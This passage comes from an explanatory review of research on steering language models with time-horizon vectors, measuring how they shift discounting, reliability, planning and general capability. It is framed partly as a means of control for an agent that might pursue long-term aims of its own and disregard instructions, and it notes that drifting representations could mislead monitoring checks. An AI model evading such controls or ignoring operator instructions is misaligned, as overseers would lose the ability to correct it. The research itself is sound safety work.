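Here w_i is the width of the stretch and q_i is the share of "now" answers. Suppose that, for a delay of one year, the model recommends taking the money now at all eight scales for the three lowest ratios, at six scales for a ratio of 1.5, at two for a ratio of 2, and at none for higher ratios.

| Ratio | Width w | Share of "now" q | w × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
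| 1.01 | 0.048 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 1.1 | 0.198 | 1 | 0.198 |
| 1.5 | 0.299 | 0.75 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 0.602 | 0.25 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.805 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.498 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.151 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.605 | | 0.625 |

The multiplier is e^0.625, or about 1.87. This model would treat 100 dollars now and 187 dollars in a year as equally good.

One weakness of the measure is that answers to very generous offers dominate the result, because the two highest ratios cover more than half of the line. If the model switched from "later" to "now" on every offer at a ratio of 10, the multiplier would grow by a factor of 4.5. The measure also has no ratios between 10 and 100, so a model that switches cleanly anywhere in that gap gets a multiplier of 31.6.

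### How far the vector moved the price of waiting

At layer 40, the multiplier changed in the expected direction on both sides. The table gives its geometric mean over the twelve delays (the twelfth root of the product of the twelve multipliers).

| Strength α | Mean multiplier | Equivalent of 100 dollars now | Recommended waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 834 dollars | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 267 dollars | 54.7% |
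| +128 | 1.12 | 112 dollars | 80.4% |

These are averages over waits from an hour to ten years, so 267 dollars doesn't correspond to any particular wait. The human controls' k of 0.013 on the questionnaire would give an average of about 3.5 over the same waits, while an average of 2.67 corresponds to a k of about 0.007. By this rough conversion, the unsteered Qwen3-32B is more patient than the human controls but less patient than the small Qwen models appeared to be.

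The effect was largest for long waits. Across the twelve delays, the median ratio between the multipliers at −128 and +128 was 4.9, but at ten years it was more than 56. When steered most strongly towards the short term, the model chose to take the money now in every valid answer about a ten-year wait, even when the later sum was 100 times larger. The multiplier is therefore capped at 100, and the true value could be much higher. The cap also makes the mean of 8.34 a slight underestimate.

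The two ends differ by a factor of 56 and one is at 100, so the other is at about 1.8. With the positive push, the model therefore treated 100 dollars now as equal to roughly 180 in ten years. That is a return of about 6 per cent a year, in line with ordinary financial advice. With the negative push, it recommended taking 100 dollars now over 10,000 in ten years, which meant turning down a return of 58 per cent a year. The ten-year answers correspond to a k of about 0.0002 with the positive push and at least 0.027 with the negative push, which is just above the figure for human heroin users.

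The random-direction control is less reassuring here than it was for the written answers. With the horizon vector, the ratio between the mean multipliers at −128 and +128 ranged from 4.55 to 14.46, depending on the layer. With random vectors, it ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, where 1 means no difference. Mráz and Shenk note that the random vectors had no consistent direction of effect, which is expected because the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. Flipping the sign turns 0.39 into about 2.6, so one random vector changed the mean multiplier by a factor of about 2.6. The horizon vector had a larger effect at every layer, but at its weakest layer the effect was less than twice as large.

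Sampling tokens randomly preserved the overall pattern but raised the unsteered mean at layer 40 from 2.67 to 3.22, so the change in sampling alone made the model look about a fifth less patient.

### Does the vector change time preference?

The money task is still the best evidence that steering changes the model's time preference, because it differs so much from the training pairs. The effect also grows with the delay, as expected from a change in discounting, which should make little difference over an hour and a large one over ten years. A general bias toward the word "now" wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

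The task can check for such a bias because some prompts offer two equal sums. Nobody should recommend waiting in these cases, so any "later" answers would show that the vector favours the later option regardless of its value. Equal offers make up an eighth of the prompts but have only a thousandth of the weight in the multiplier. If the model never recommended waiting on them at +128, it must have recommended waiting on 92 per cent of the rest. The share of "later" answers to equal offers would show how much of the effect is bias.

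The layer where the vector works best also differs between the two tests. At layer 44, the best layer for written answers, the positive push lowered the multiplier only from 3.22 to 2.36 with random sampling, compared with a drop to 1.10 at layer 32. If both tests measured one underlying time preference, the layers that changed the results of one test should usually have changed the results of the other. The vector probably affects several things at once, and each test measures a different mixture of them.

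For AI safety, the larger limitation is that the model was giving advice. It had nothing to gain from either sum and was predicting what a good answer to the user would be. An adviser may recommend 100 dollars today because the user seems to need the cash, or because an offer of 10,000 dollars in ten years sounds like a fraud. Steering could make the model give such concerns more weight without changing how much it values later outcomes when it pursues a goal of its own.

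The job search comes closer to that situation, because the prompt makes the model the worker and tells it to maximise its own lifetime income. Cook and colleagues tried to steer it with vectors for patience and for risk tolerance, built from contrasting prompts. Neither kind worked consistently. In one example, a risk vector moved Phi 4's estimated β over a wide range, up to about 0.85, while Gemma 3's estimate didn't change at any steering strength. The patience vectors were no more effective than the risk vectors, so even where steering worked, the researchers couldn't tell whether they had changed the model's patience or its attitude to the risk of waiting.

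## How reliably the effect holds across prompts, conversations and models

A steering vector can change a model's answers on average while leaving many of them unchanged and shifting others in the wrong direction. That may not matter to someone who wants slightly more far-sighted business advice, but it matters a lot to an operator who wants to restrain an agent, because the agent might do harm through the few decisions that the vector fails to change.

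### The myopic-reward vector in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues made the earliest vector of this kind, "Myopic Reward", for Llama 2 in 2023. It points towards the short term, so adding it corresponds to subtracting a horizon vector.

The researchers computed the steering vector from 950 two-option questions in a collection that Anthropic released to test models for risky tendencies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* quotes one that offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The researchers tested the vector on 50 other questions, first with the two options shown and then without them, so the model had to write its own answer. GPT-4 scored the written answers from 0 (far-sighted) to 10 (entirely short-term).

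They also compared steering with fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's parameters. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Fine-tuning | Test | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probability of the myopic option | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| None | Score for written answers | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Towards myopia | Probability of the myopic option | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
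| Towards myopia | Score for written answers | 0.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Away from myopia | Probability of the myopic option | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Away from myopia | Score for written answers | 0.20 | 0.92 | 6.00 |

Results from one answer format or model size don't reliably predict results from another. Without fine-tuning, adding the vector had almost no effect on the multiple-choice answers, even though the probability had room to rise, since fine-tuning raised it to 0.99. But adding the same vector more than doubled the score for written answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector changed the multiple-choice answers more than subtracting it did, while in the smaller model subtracting it changed them more.

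When offered a cupcake now or a double portion in 30 minutes, the model with the vector added chose the cupcake now and wrote "I'm just too excited and can't wait to enjoy it". GPT-4's score could reflect either the impatient choice or the excitable tone.

Fine-tuning had the larger effect on multiple-choice answers, the format the researchers trained on, while steering had the larger effect on written ones. The researchers didn't optimise the fine-tuning, so better settings might have narrowed the gap on written answers. In the last row of the table, fine-tuning had removed nearly all the myopic multiple-choice answers, but adding the vector still made the written answers more myopic. Their score rose to 6.00, higher than in the model without fine-tuning.

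### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual questions instead of averages. They tested 40 behaviours, including myopic reward, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question they calculated

m = logit(intended answer) − logit(other answer)

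where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. They measured m at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line, whose slope they called steerability. If the slope is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer, and they call the question anti-steerable.

Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes. Myopic reward was among the behaviours with a low median slope, and its questions formed two separate clusters. An average is a poor summary of a set like this. If half the questions had a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average would be 1, which looks like moderate success even though no question had that slope.

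The position of the answer may explain part of the split. Tan and colleagues made (A) the intended answer as often as (B), but many vectors still worked much better when the intended answer was one particular letter. Balancing the examples keeps the letter out of the vector but doesn't make the model equally easy to push towards both letters. For myopic reward, two clusters could also arise if the vector worked on one type of question, such as those about money, but not on another.

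*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement for 36 of these behaviours in the same Llama model. On about a third of all questions, the vector lowered m, the opposite of the intended effect. The share ranged from 3 per cent for the most reliable behaviour to 50 per cent for the least. These counts include very small decreases, so they don't mean that a third of the model's answers changed for the worse.

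Mráz and Shenk's choice rates for Qwen3-32B don't show whether steering moved some answers in the opposite direction. On their 100 explicit questions, the strongest steering towards the short term at layer 44 lowered the share of long-term choices from 76.8 to 33.7 per cent. This could mean that about 43 questions switched to the short-term answer and none switched the other way, or that about 50 switched to the short term and 7 to the long term.

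### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

A difference of means represents the individual questions well only if their differences point in roughly the same direction. In the worked example with two entries, the differences were (2, 0) for the household budget and (4, 0) for the software failure, so their directions were identical. Suppose a third question has the difference (−1, 3). The average becomes (1.67, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.86 with the first two differences but only 0.22 with the third. Adding this vector on a question like the third would mostly move the stream in a direction that has little to do with how the model represents that question's two answers.

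Braun and colleagues found that behaviours whose individual differences were closer to the steering vector had larger average shifts and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The discriminability index d′ also predicted both.

There is a quick way to check the agreement. If all the individual differences have length L, the length of their average is

‖d‖ = L × (average cosine similarity with d)

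so an average much shorter than a typical difference is a warning sign. The vector that Rios-Sialer and colleagues built had a length of 30.3 before scaling. If a typical difference in their data were 35 long, the average similarity would be about 0.87, and the vector would probably be reliable. If a typical difference were 100 long, the similarity would be about 0.30. Anyone who has recorded the activations to build a vector can calculate this without running the model again.

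The results from Qwen3-32B loosely fit the other predictor, d′. Mráz and Shenk's direction classified explicit answers with 96 per cent accuracy and implicit answers with 77 per cent. If both classes form bell curves of equal width, those accuracies correspond to d′ values of about 3.5 and 1.5. Steering also moved choices more on the explicit questions (59.4 percentage points) than on the implicit ones (36.5). But the accuracies and the choice rates come from different layers, and two sets of questions are too few to establish a pattern.

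Collecting more examples does not solve the problem. Braun found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer thesis on the same experiments, that for most behaviours, vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs. Changing how the examples are written didn't help much either. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, some with an added instruction or five sample answers, and none was clearly best.

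But the seven formats produced very different vectors. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, meaning they were almost at right angles, yet their average effects were similar. Two research groups could therefore both shift a model's patience without finding the same direction. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour along a single coherent direction. They tested only one model, and only with multiple-choice questions.

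### Over a long conversation

An agent that runs a shop for a year would work through a very long series of messages, but almost all tests of horizon vectors use a single question. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. The researchers found directions for concepts such as factuality and ethics, then tracked how a model's representations moved along them during a conversation. The model could represent information as factual at the start and non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

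The changes affected information relevant to the conversation, while generic information stayed mostly unchanged. If horizon directions behave the same way, they could be hard to monitor. An operator might pause the shop agent in September, ask it a few standard questions about choosing between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars next week, and find that the vector still works. The agent's view of its suppliers and stock, which it has been discussing for months, could have shifted without affecting those answers. A better check would ask about decisions the agent is facing.

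These directions concerned factuality and ethics, so it is not yet known whether horizon directions drift. Rios-Sialer and colleagues have not yet tested conversations or agents, where they say representations of time may shift from turn to turn.

### Models that reason before answering

A model that reasons in writing before it answers may produce hundreds of tokens between the question and its choice. If the vector acts on all of them, the effect could build up, because each short-sighted sentence makes another more likely. The model could instead notice an odd argument in its reasoning and correct it. Short answers don't show which happens.

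Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose to steer a model that doesn't reason before answering, because a block of reasoning would shift the positions of later tokens and make patching difficult. Their questionnaire results suggest that steering may work differently when a model does reason. Without any steering vector, a few sentences of reasoning made the smaller Qwen model choose the immediate money almost every time and pushed the larger one towards waiting. A steering strength that works without reasoning may therefore be too weak or too strong with it.

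### From one model to another

A vector made for one model usually can't be added to another, because the two models' residual streams may differ in width and each model represents concepts along its own directions. Closely related models are an exception. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors from the base version of Llama 2, before its training as a chat assistant, and used them to steer the chat version. The effect carried over well, especially between layers 10 and 15.

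Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 were usually easy to steer in Qwen, an unrelated model, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that success depends more on the dataset than on the model. If so, myopic reward, which was hard to steer in their tests, would probably be hard to steer in other models too. But Hundia and colleagues later raised the share of myopic answers to between 92 and 100 per cent in newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, after choosing the best layer for each. Their success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also makes it more likely that an experimental fault caused the near-zero patching effect Gupta and Shenk saw in Llama-3.1-8B.

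Cook and colleagues had much less success with patience vectors in a simulated job search, possibly because the job search looked nothing like the examples used to build the vectors. Hundia and colleagues tested their vectors on questions that closely resembled the examples used to build them. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 review, criticizes researchers across the field for mostly evaluating each method on datasets made for it and often leaving out common benchmarks. The horizon papers have the same weakness. Their two steering experiments used different questions, steering strengths and measures, and both used Qwen3 models.

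### Will steering weaken as models improve?

The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering with a single vector will become less useful as models become more capable. A capable model can recover from weak steering, much as a person can ignore an intrusive thought, but strong steering damages the model's reasoning. Steering is useful only at strengths between these limits, and the author expects that range to disappear as models get better at understanding text they have already written.

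One experiment used steering to try to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes give a wrong answer. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon), and the steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. The experiment measured how many answers contained "owl" as the steering strength increased, and used five simple Python problems to check for damage. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left much of their coding ability intact. The larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend with size.

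This small experiment derived each vector from a single pair of words and measured damage only crudely, with five coding problems. The author also suspects that false facts are unusually hard to induce, because larger models store what they know with more redundancy. Commenters replied that steering more layers or using better vectors might work, and one reported that a method acting on the model's weights showed no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters. The author answered that safety would then depend on steering methods continuing to improve as fast as the models do.

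Time preference may be easier to change than a fact, since a model has no single correct level of patience to recall. Under the strongest steering, Qwen3-32B recommended 100 dollars now over 10,000 dollars in ten years and could still give a valid answer. This is some evidence against an early breakdown, but no model in the horizon papers is larger, and they include no comparable test across several model sizes. For the most capable models, the essay says only that more elaborate methods, such as removing individual features, seem to work on Claude models.

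The essay also cites Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge. It brought up the bridge constantly and inappropriately, but it didn't plan its conversations to reach the subject. A model steered towards the short term might similarly keep talking about today's results without organising its actions around them.

### Simply asking

An operator could try telling the model what to care about before using a vector. Panickssery and colleagues compared instructions with vectors in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their short-term instruction was "You are myopic and only care about immediate short-term reward", and their long-term instruction told the model that it was far-sighted. The table gives the average probability of the myopic answer.

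| Instruction | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Be myopic | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Be far-sighted | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The instruction had a larger effect than the steering vector towards the short term, but the two were about equally effective towards the long term. Combining them usually had the largest effect. The researchers argue that a vector gives finer control because its strength is adjustable, but say that better prompts might have narrowed the gap for behaviours where steering outperformed prompting. A commenter on the essay about Gemma 3 cites AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, for the finding that adding vectors works no better than a well-designed prompt.

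The vector's effect also depends on the instruction. Going by the averages in the table, adding the vector multiplied the odds of a myopic answer by about 3.7 when the model had been told to be myopic, by 2.0 with no instruction, and by only 1.4 when it had been told to be far-sighted. Tan and colleagues found a similar tendency when they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each of their 40 behaviours. The vectors usually carried over less well to prompts that changed the unsteered model's behaviour, although the correlation was weak in Llama (−0.26) and moderate in Qwen (−0.46).

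Steering towards the short term seems to have the least effect when the instructions tell the model to plan far ahead. This is a problem for anyone who wants to shorten an agent's horizon, because a shop agent, for example, would probably be told to plan for the whole year. However, a vector can sometimes counteract an instruction. With the myopic instruction in place, subtracting the vector lowered the probability from 0.81 to 0.48, almost to its level without any instruction.

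### What a stated deadline does

None of the horizon papers compares its steering vector with a prompt. The closest is the investment test that Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran on 30 models without steering, which shows how well an ordinary sentence about a deadline can control a model's choices. Its 960 prompts covered every combination of ten deadline conditions (nine deadlines and no deadline), three sizes of the later sum, eight descriptions of the situation, two orders of the options and two label styles.

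The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option. The correct figure is zero for deadlines of up to five years. With a deadline of ten years or more, both options could pay out in time, and the ten-year option was worth more.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
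| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The two small models failed in different ways. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 mostly picked whichever option came first. With deadlines of one to five years, swapping the order changed its answer in 94 to 100 per cent of pairs. Qwen3-4B got worse as the deadline moved from one year to five. A longer deadline seems to have pushed it towards the long-term option, whether or not the money would arrive in time. A horizon vector could easily produce the same mistake by making a model favour whatever sounds long-term without making it better at judging when things happen.

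The small Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering responded to the deadline in a graded way, but they still often chose money that would arrive too late. Most models did better when the prompt described a committee's decision or stressed the trade-off, and worse when it described a personal choice.

Several large commercial models, by contrast, followed the deadline almost perfectly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the Claude models applied a fixed rule, choosing the short-term option for any deadline under ten years. Correct reasoning would produce the same switch, because the later sum arrives in exactly ten years. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence of a crude rule, since at deadlines of 20 and 50 years their choices began to depend on the order in which the options were listed. Claude Opus 4.7 still chose the ten-year option 97 to 99 per cent of the time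 at those deadlines, so its answers fit either explanation. Moving the later payment to seven years would distinguish between the two.

For these models, one sentence was enough to stop nearly all choices that would pay out too late. In Mráz and Shenk's separate test with offers of money, Qwen3-32B still recommended the later sum 36.3 per cent of the time under the strongest steering towards the short term at layer 40. The comparison is loose, because a model can obey a deadline without becoming less patient. A fair test would give one model the same offers of money four times: with no intervention, with an instruction to care only about the short term, with the vector, and with both.

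Even if the instruction worked better, there would be a reason to keep studying the vector, which changes the activations whether or not the model would follow the instruction. An operator who fears that an agent has long-term aims of its own can't assume that it will follow instructions.

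## Effects on capability and on planning itself

A horizon vector could make the model worse at unrelated tasks. It could also affect how well the model plans and how far ahead, not only its answers to questions about time.

### Travel plans from a steered model

Mráz and Shenk used TravelPlanner to test whether steering affects planning. In this benchmark, a model must produce a complete itinerary with transport, accommodation, meals and attractions for each day of a trip, within a budget and other constraints. They steered Qwen3-32B at layer 40 and used the 180 queries in the validation set, 20 for each combination of three difficulty levels and three trip lengths.

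Mráz and Shenk's main measure was the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed, pooled across all queries. Moderate steering towards the long term raised this share. Steering towards the short term lowered it, as did the strongest long-term setting, α = 128. They think that setting pushed the model so far from its normal activity that its writing began to lose coherence.

The benchmark's other scores had little room to change. Without steering, the model already delivered a plan for 96.7 per cent of queries. The share of plans that passed every commonsense check was close to zero, and the scores for hard constraints and for passing all checks at once were also close to zero.

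A made-up example shows why steering's effect is hard to detect when scores are near zero. Suppose each plan faces eight checks and passes each one independently with a probability of 0.60. About 3 of the 180 plans (1.7 per cent) would then pass all eight. If steering raised the probability to 0.65, about 6 plans would pass all eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of individual checks passed would rise from 864 to 936 out of 1,440, which is much easier to detect. But real checks aren't independent, because one bad decision can make a plan fail several of them, so 1,440 real checks provide less information than 1,440 independent ones.

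The evidence is still limited. Mráz and Shenk tested only layer 40 because each query takes a lot of computing. That layer may not be typical, since their vector had worked best at layer 44 for written choices and at layer 32 for money. They don't know which checks changed. They also report no random-direction control for this test, so steering in any direction at that strength might cause the loss at α = 128. If a missing plan counts as failing all its checks, a few queries with no usable plan could account for part of the loss.

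A better score also wouldn't mean that the model planned further ahead. The trip lasts the same number of days with or without the vector, and planning it doesn't require giving up something now for a larger reward later, so a change in time preference alone should have left the score about the same. A more likely explanation is that the vector also encodes thoroughness. Mráz and Shenk describe their long-term answers as more systemic and preventive, and their short-term answers as more local and reactive. A model steered towards the long-term style might leave out fewer details, such as the hotel for the last night.

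Steering at high strength may also have caused damage in simpler tests. On the money questions at layer 40, the software could interpret every unsteered answer, but it failed on 2 of 768 at α = −128 and on 4 at α = 128. On the written choices at layer 44, the failure rate nearly doubled at α = 128, to 12.2 per cent. A model has many more chances to go wrong in an itinerary than in a reply of a few words, so these rates probably understate the damage to longer work.

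### How far ahead models look

Testing whether steering changes how far ahead a model plans requires knowing how far ahead it plans without steering. Evidence suggests that this lookahead is usually short and depends on the task.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on their twelve tasks and Qwen3-32B, the model that Mráz and Shenk steered. They let each model reason step by step and trained probes on its activations to predict the next few tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer.

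In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence, which it does by counting. The probe could read the answer only once the counting was done. Just after Qwen3-32B had counted the next-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Just after the last digit, the probability was 0.94.

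Parity is an extreme case, because the models answer it almost at random when they can't write out their reasoning, and a probe can't find an answer that the model can't compute yet. On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes found signs of the answer in the first few tokens of reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret the signs as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan.

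The probes also predicted upcoming tokens only a short way ahead. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy then declined. Accuracy persisted over more positions only in tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. The length of the reasoning was hard to predict except where it could be inferred from the length of the question.

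Xu and colleagues call this short lookahead a "myopic horizon", but it isn't myopia in the AI-safety sense. The model can write a week-long itinerary without representing day seven in its activations while it writes day one, because it can read back what it has already written.

Results on ordinary text are similar. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the token several places ahead in a general collection of text. When predicting eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

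### Rhymes as a test of planning

Rhyming couplets are more promising, because a good second line has to lead to a suitable rhyming word. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation at the end of first lines with one rhyme from the average for another rhyme, then added it at a single token at the end of the first line. The model generated everything after that token without further steering.

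Steering at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in nearly all the models. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced a correct rhyme without steering. Steering could also change the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote a second line about a place "where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light", where the earlier words lead up to the new ending.

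Ma and Rui tried to determine whether a model stores a plan for the rhyme at the line break or looks back at the rhyme word when it needs it. They patched activations at the last word of the first line and at the line break after it. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested. But patching the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B it had almost no effect, whereas patching the last word worked well at every layer.

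Qwen3-32B seems to keep referring back to the word it has to rhyme with. Changing that word's activation may therefore change the model's task more than a plan it has already made. Even so, the words leading up to the rhyme also change, which suggests that the model prepares somewhat for the ending.

A stricter test finds planning less often. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) counted a case as planning only if the model's activations contained a component that represented a later word, and if suppressing that component removed the word and changed both the next token and the words in between. An earlier study had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme in a couplet about a carrot. Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet with "habit", but the components for that word affected the output only at the very end, so the model was improvising.

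The same small model sometimes planned when writing code. To sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma inside the sort command in preparation for a later "1", which tells the program to sort by the second element. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the component for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

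In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured the statistical dependence between compressed summaries of a model's activations instead of using probes. They found that the planning horizon depends on the task. Activations before the answer contained information about distant tokens when the task required it, and mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. Training models to predict several tokens at once modestly lengthened this horizon.

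### Would a horizon vector change lookahead?

There is no strong reason to expect steering with a horizon vector to make the model plan more tokens ahead as it writes. Researchers make the vector from answers that differ in what they recommend, while lookahead is part of how the model produces any recommendation. Writing "Take the 500 dollars in ten years" requires no more lookahead than writing "take the 100 dollars today". A steered model could come to prefer later rewards while probes showed it still planning two or three tokens ahead, as before.

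The vector could still affect lookahead by accident. It changes the activations that store any preparation for later tokens, so strong steering might overwrite some of that preparation. This would damage lookahead rather than shorten the planning horizon, and it would probably happen whichever direction the vector pointed.

Researchers could test whether steering changes lookahead by repeating the lookahead measurements with the vector switched on. Qwen3-32B would suit this test because Mráz and Shenk have a vector for it and Xu and colleagues have released their code. The model would process the same texts with the vector added, with it subtracted, with a random vector of the same length, and with no vector. The texts need to be the same because short, urgent sentences may be easier to predict. The probes would need retraining for each condition, or they might fail only because steering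 had made the activations unfamiliar.

If the vector controls lookahead, accuracy several tokens ahead should rise when researchers add it and fall when they subtract it. If the vector just disturbs the model, accuracy should fall in both cases, and the random vector should lower it by a similar amount. If accuracy doesn't change but the model's choices about money do, the vector has changed the model's preference but not its lookahead. Because probes can detect information that a model never uses, the rhyme experiments would also be worth repeating on the steered model, to see whether it still prepares for a new ending.

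A model can also plan more by writing more. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, built a vector from wordy and terse answers and used it to change the length of written reasoning in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The reasoning lengthened gradually until the text ran to the limit or collapsed. Shortening was much more abrupt, and cut the reasoning by only 12 to 30 per cent, depending on the model, before steering began to produce empty replies. These figures are rough because each strength was tested on about ten prompts, but they suggest that cutting a model's explicit planning with a vector may be harder than extending it.

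### What steering costs in general knowledge

Researchers usually check for general damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues used ten questions from each subject and cut each question to two options, so that guessing would score 0.50. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Adding the myopic-reward vector raised this to 0.65, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.61.

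"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" concludes that steering had no significant effect on MMLU. This seems fair for the myopia vector, since changes of 0.02 on 570 questions may be noise. But the unsteered model scored only 0.13 above chance, so small differences matter more than they appear to. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57, which removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

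MMLU scores can also fail to show the damage when the vector is added only at the last token. A model answers a multiple-choice question in a single pass, so the vector acts once. In a written answer of 300 tokens, it acts 300 times, and each disturbed token becomes part of the input for later tokens. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they steered all tokens, it fell from 0.80 to 0.36, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. They switched to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing.

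Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the prompt, so their MMLU test probably had the same limitation. MMLU would also have this limitation for the vector from Mráz and Shenk, so written mathematics would be a better test of that vector.

### Why harm can grow faster than benefit

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, argue that the benefit of steering grows roughly in proportion to its strength, while the harm grows with the square of its strength. If they are right, the benefit outweighs the harm only when steering is weak.

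They measure the benefit as B, the probability of a desired answer minus the probability of an undesired one, so B runs from −1 to 1. If the vector separates the two kinds of answer in the model's final layer, then

B ≥ tanh(aα + artanh B₀)

Here B₀ is the value without steering, and a measures how much each unit of strength favours the desired answer. The function tanh is nearly linear around zero and flattens as it approaches 1.

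The harm comes from questions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that the vector acts on these as random noise, raising the scores of wrong answers as often as it lowers them. Suppose it raises a wrong answer's score, relative to the right one, by bα on half the questions and lowers it by bα on the rest. The odds of the wrong answer are then e^(bα) times as large on one half and e^(−bα) times as large on the other. The average of these is

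(e^(bα) + e^(−bα)) / 2 ≈ 1 + b²α²/2

The parts proportional to α cancel, which leaves a loss that depends on α². If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, the probability with steering is roughly

P = P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + b²α²/2))

Wolf and colleagues prove a looser version of this, an upper limit with extra constants that holds for most questions. To check the shape of the curves, they steered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on harmful requests and racist statements. The benefit followed the tanh curve, with *a* between 0.5 and 3. The probability of correct MMLU answers fell along a curve like the one above, with *b* between 0.33 and 0.66, and performance on programming problems also peaked near zero steering strength.

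For example, suppose that a and b are both 0.5, and that the unsteered model gives the desired answer half the time (B₀ = 0) and answers 80 per cent of unrelated questions correctly.

| Strength α | Desired answers | Correct answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 65% |
| 4 | 98% | 57% |

Raising α from 0 to 1 increases the desired behaviour by 23 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points. Raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3 points of desired behaviour and lowers accuracy by 8. Someone who wants somewhat more patient advice could stop at α = 1, but a restraint that almost never fails requires the higher strengths at the bottom of the table, where each further gain is small and accuracy falls more.

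These strengths aren't comparable with those in the horizon papers, because Wolf and colleagues added vectors at several layers and used different models. The theory predicts the shape of the curves better than their size. When the researchers estimated the parameter *a* directly from activations, they got 0.1 to 0.4, well below the 0.5 to 3 that fitted the behaviour.

Both assumptions can fail for a horizon vector. The benefit formula assumes that the vector favours the desired answer on each question, but Braun and colleagues found that their vectors pushed the wrong way on about a third of questions. The other assumption is that the task is unrelated to the vector, but trip planning is probably related to a vector made from long-term and short-term answers. If the vector acted as pure noise, steering in either direction would make the model worse, yet a moderate push towards the long term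 helped on TravelPlanner.

A small change to the formula accounts for this. If the vector also carries something useful for the task, such as thoroughness, the part proportional to α no longer cancels:

change in score ≈ cα − dα²

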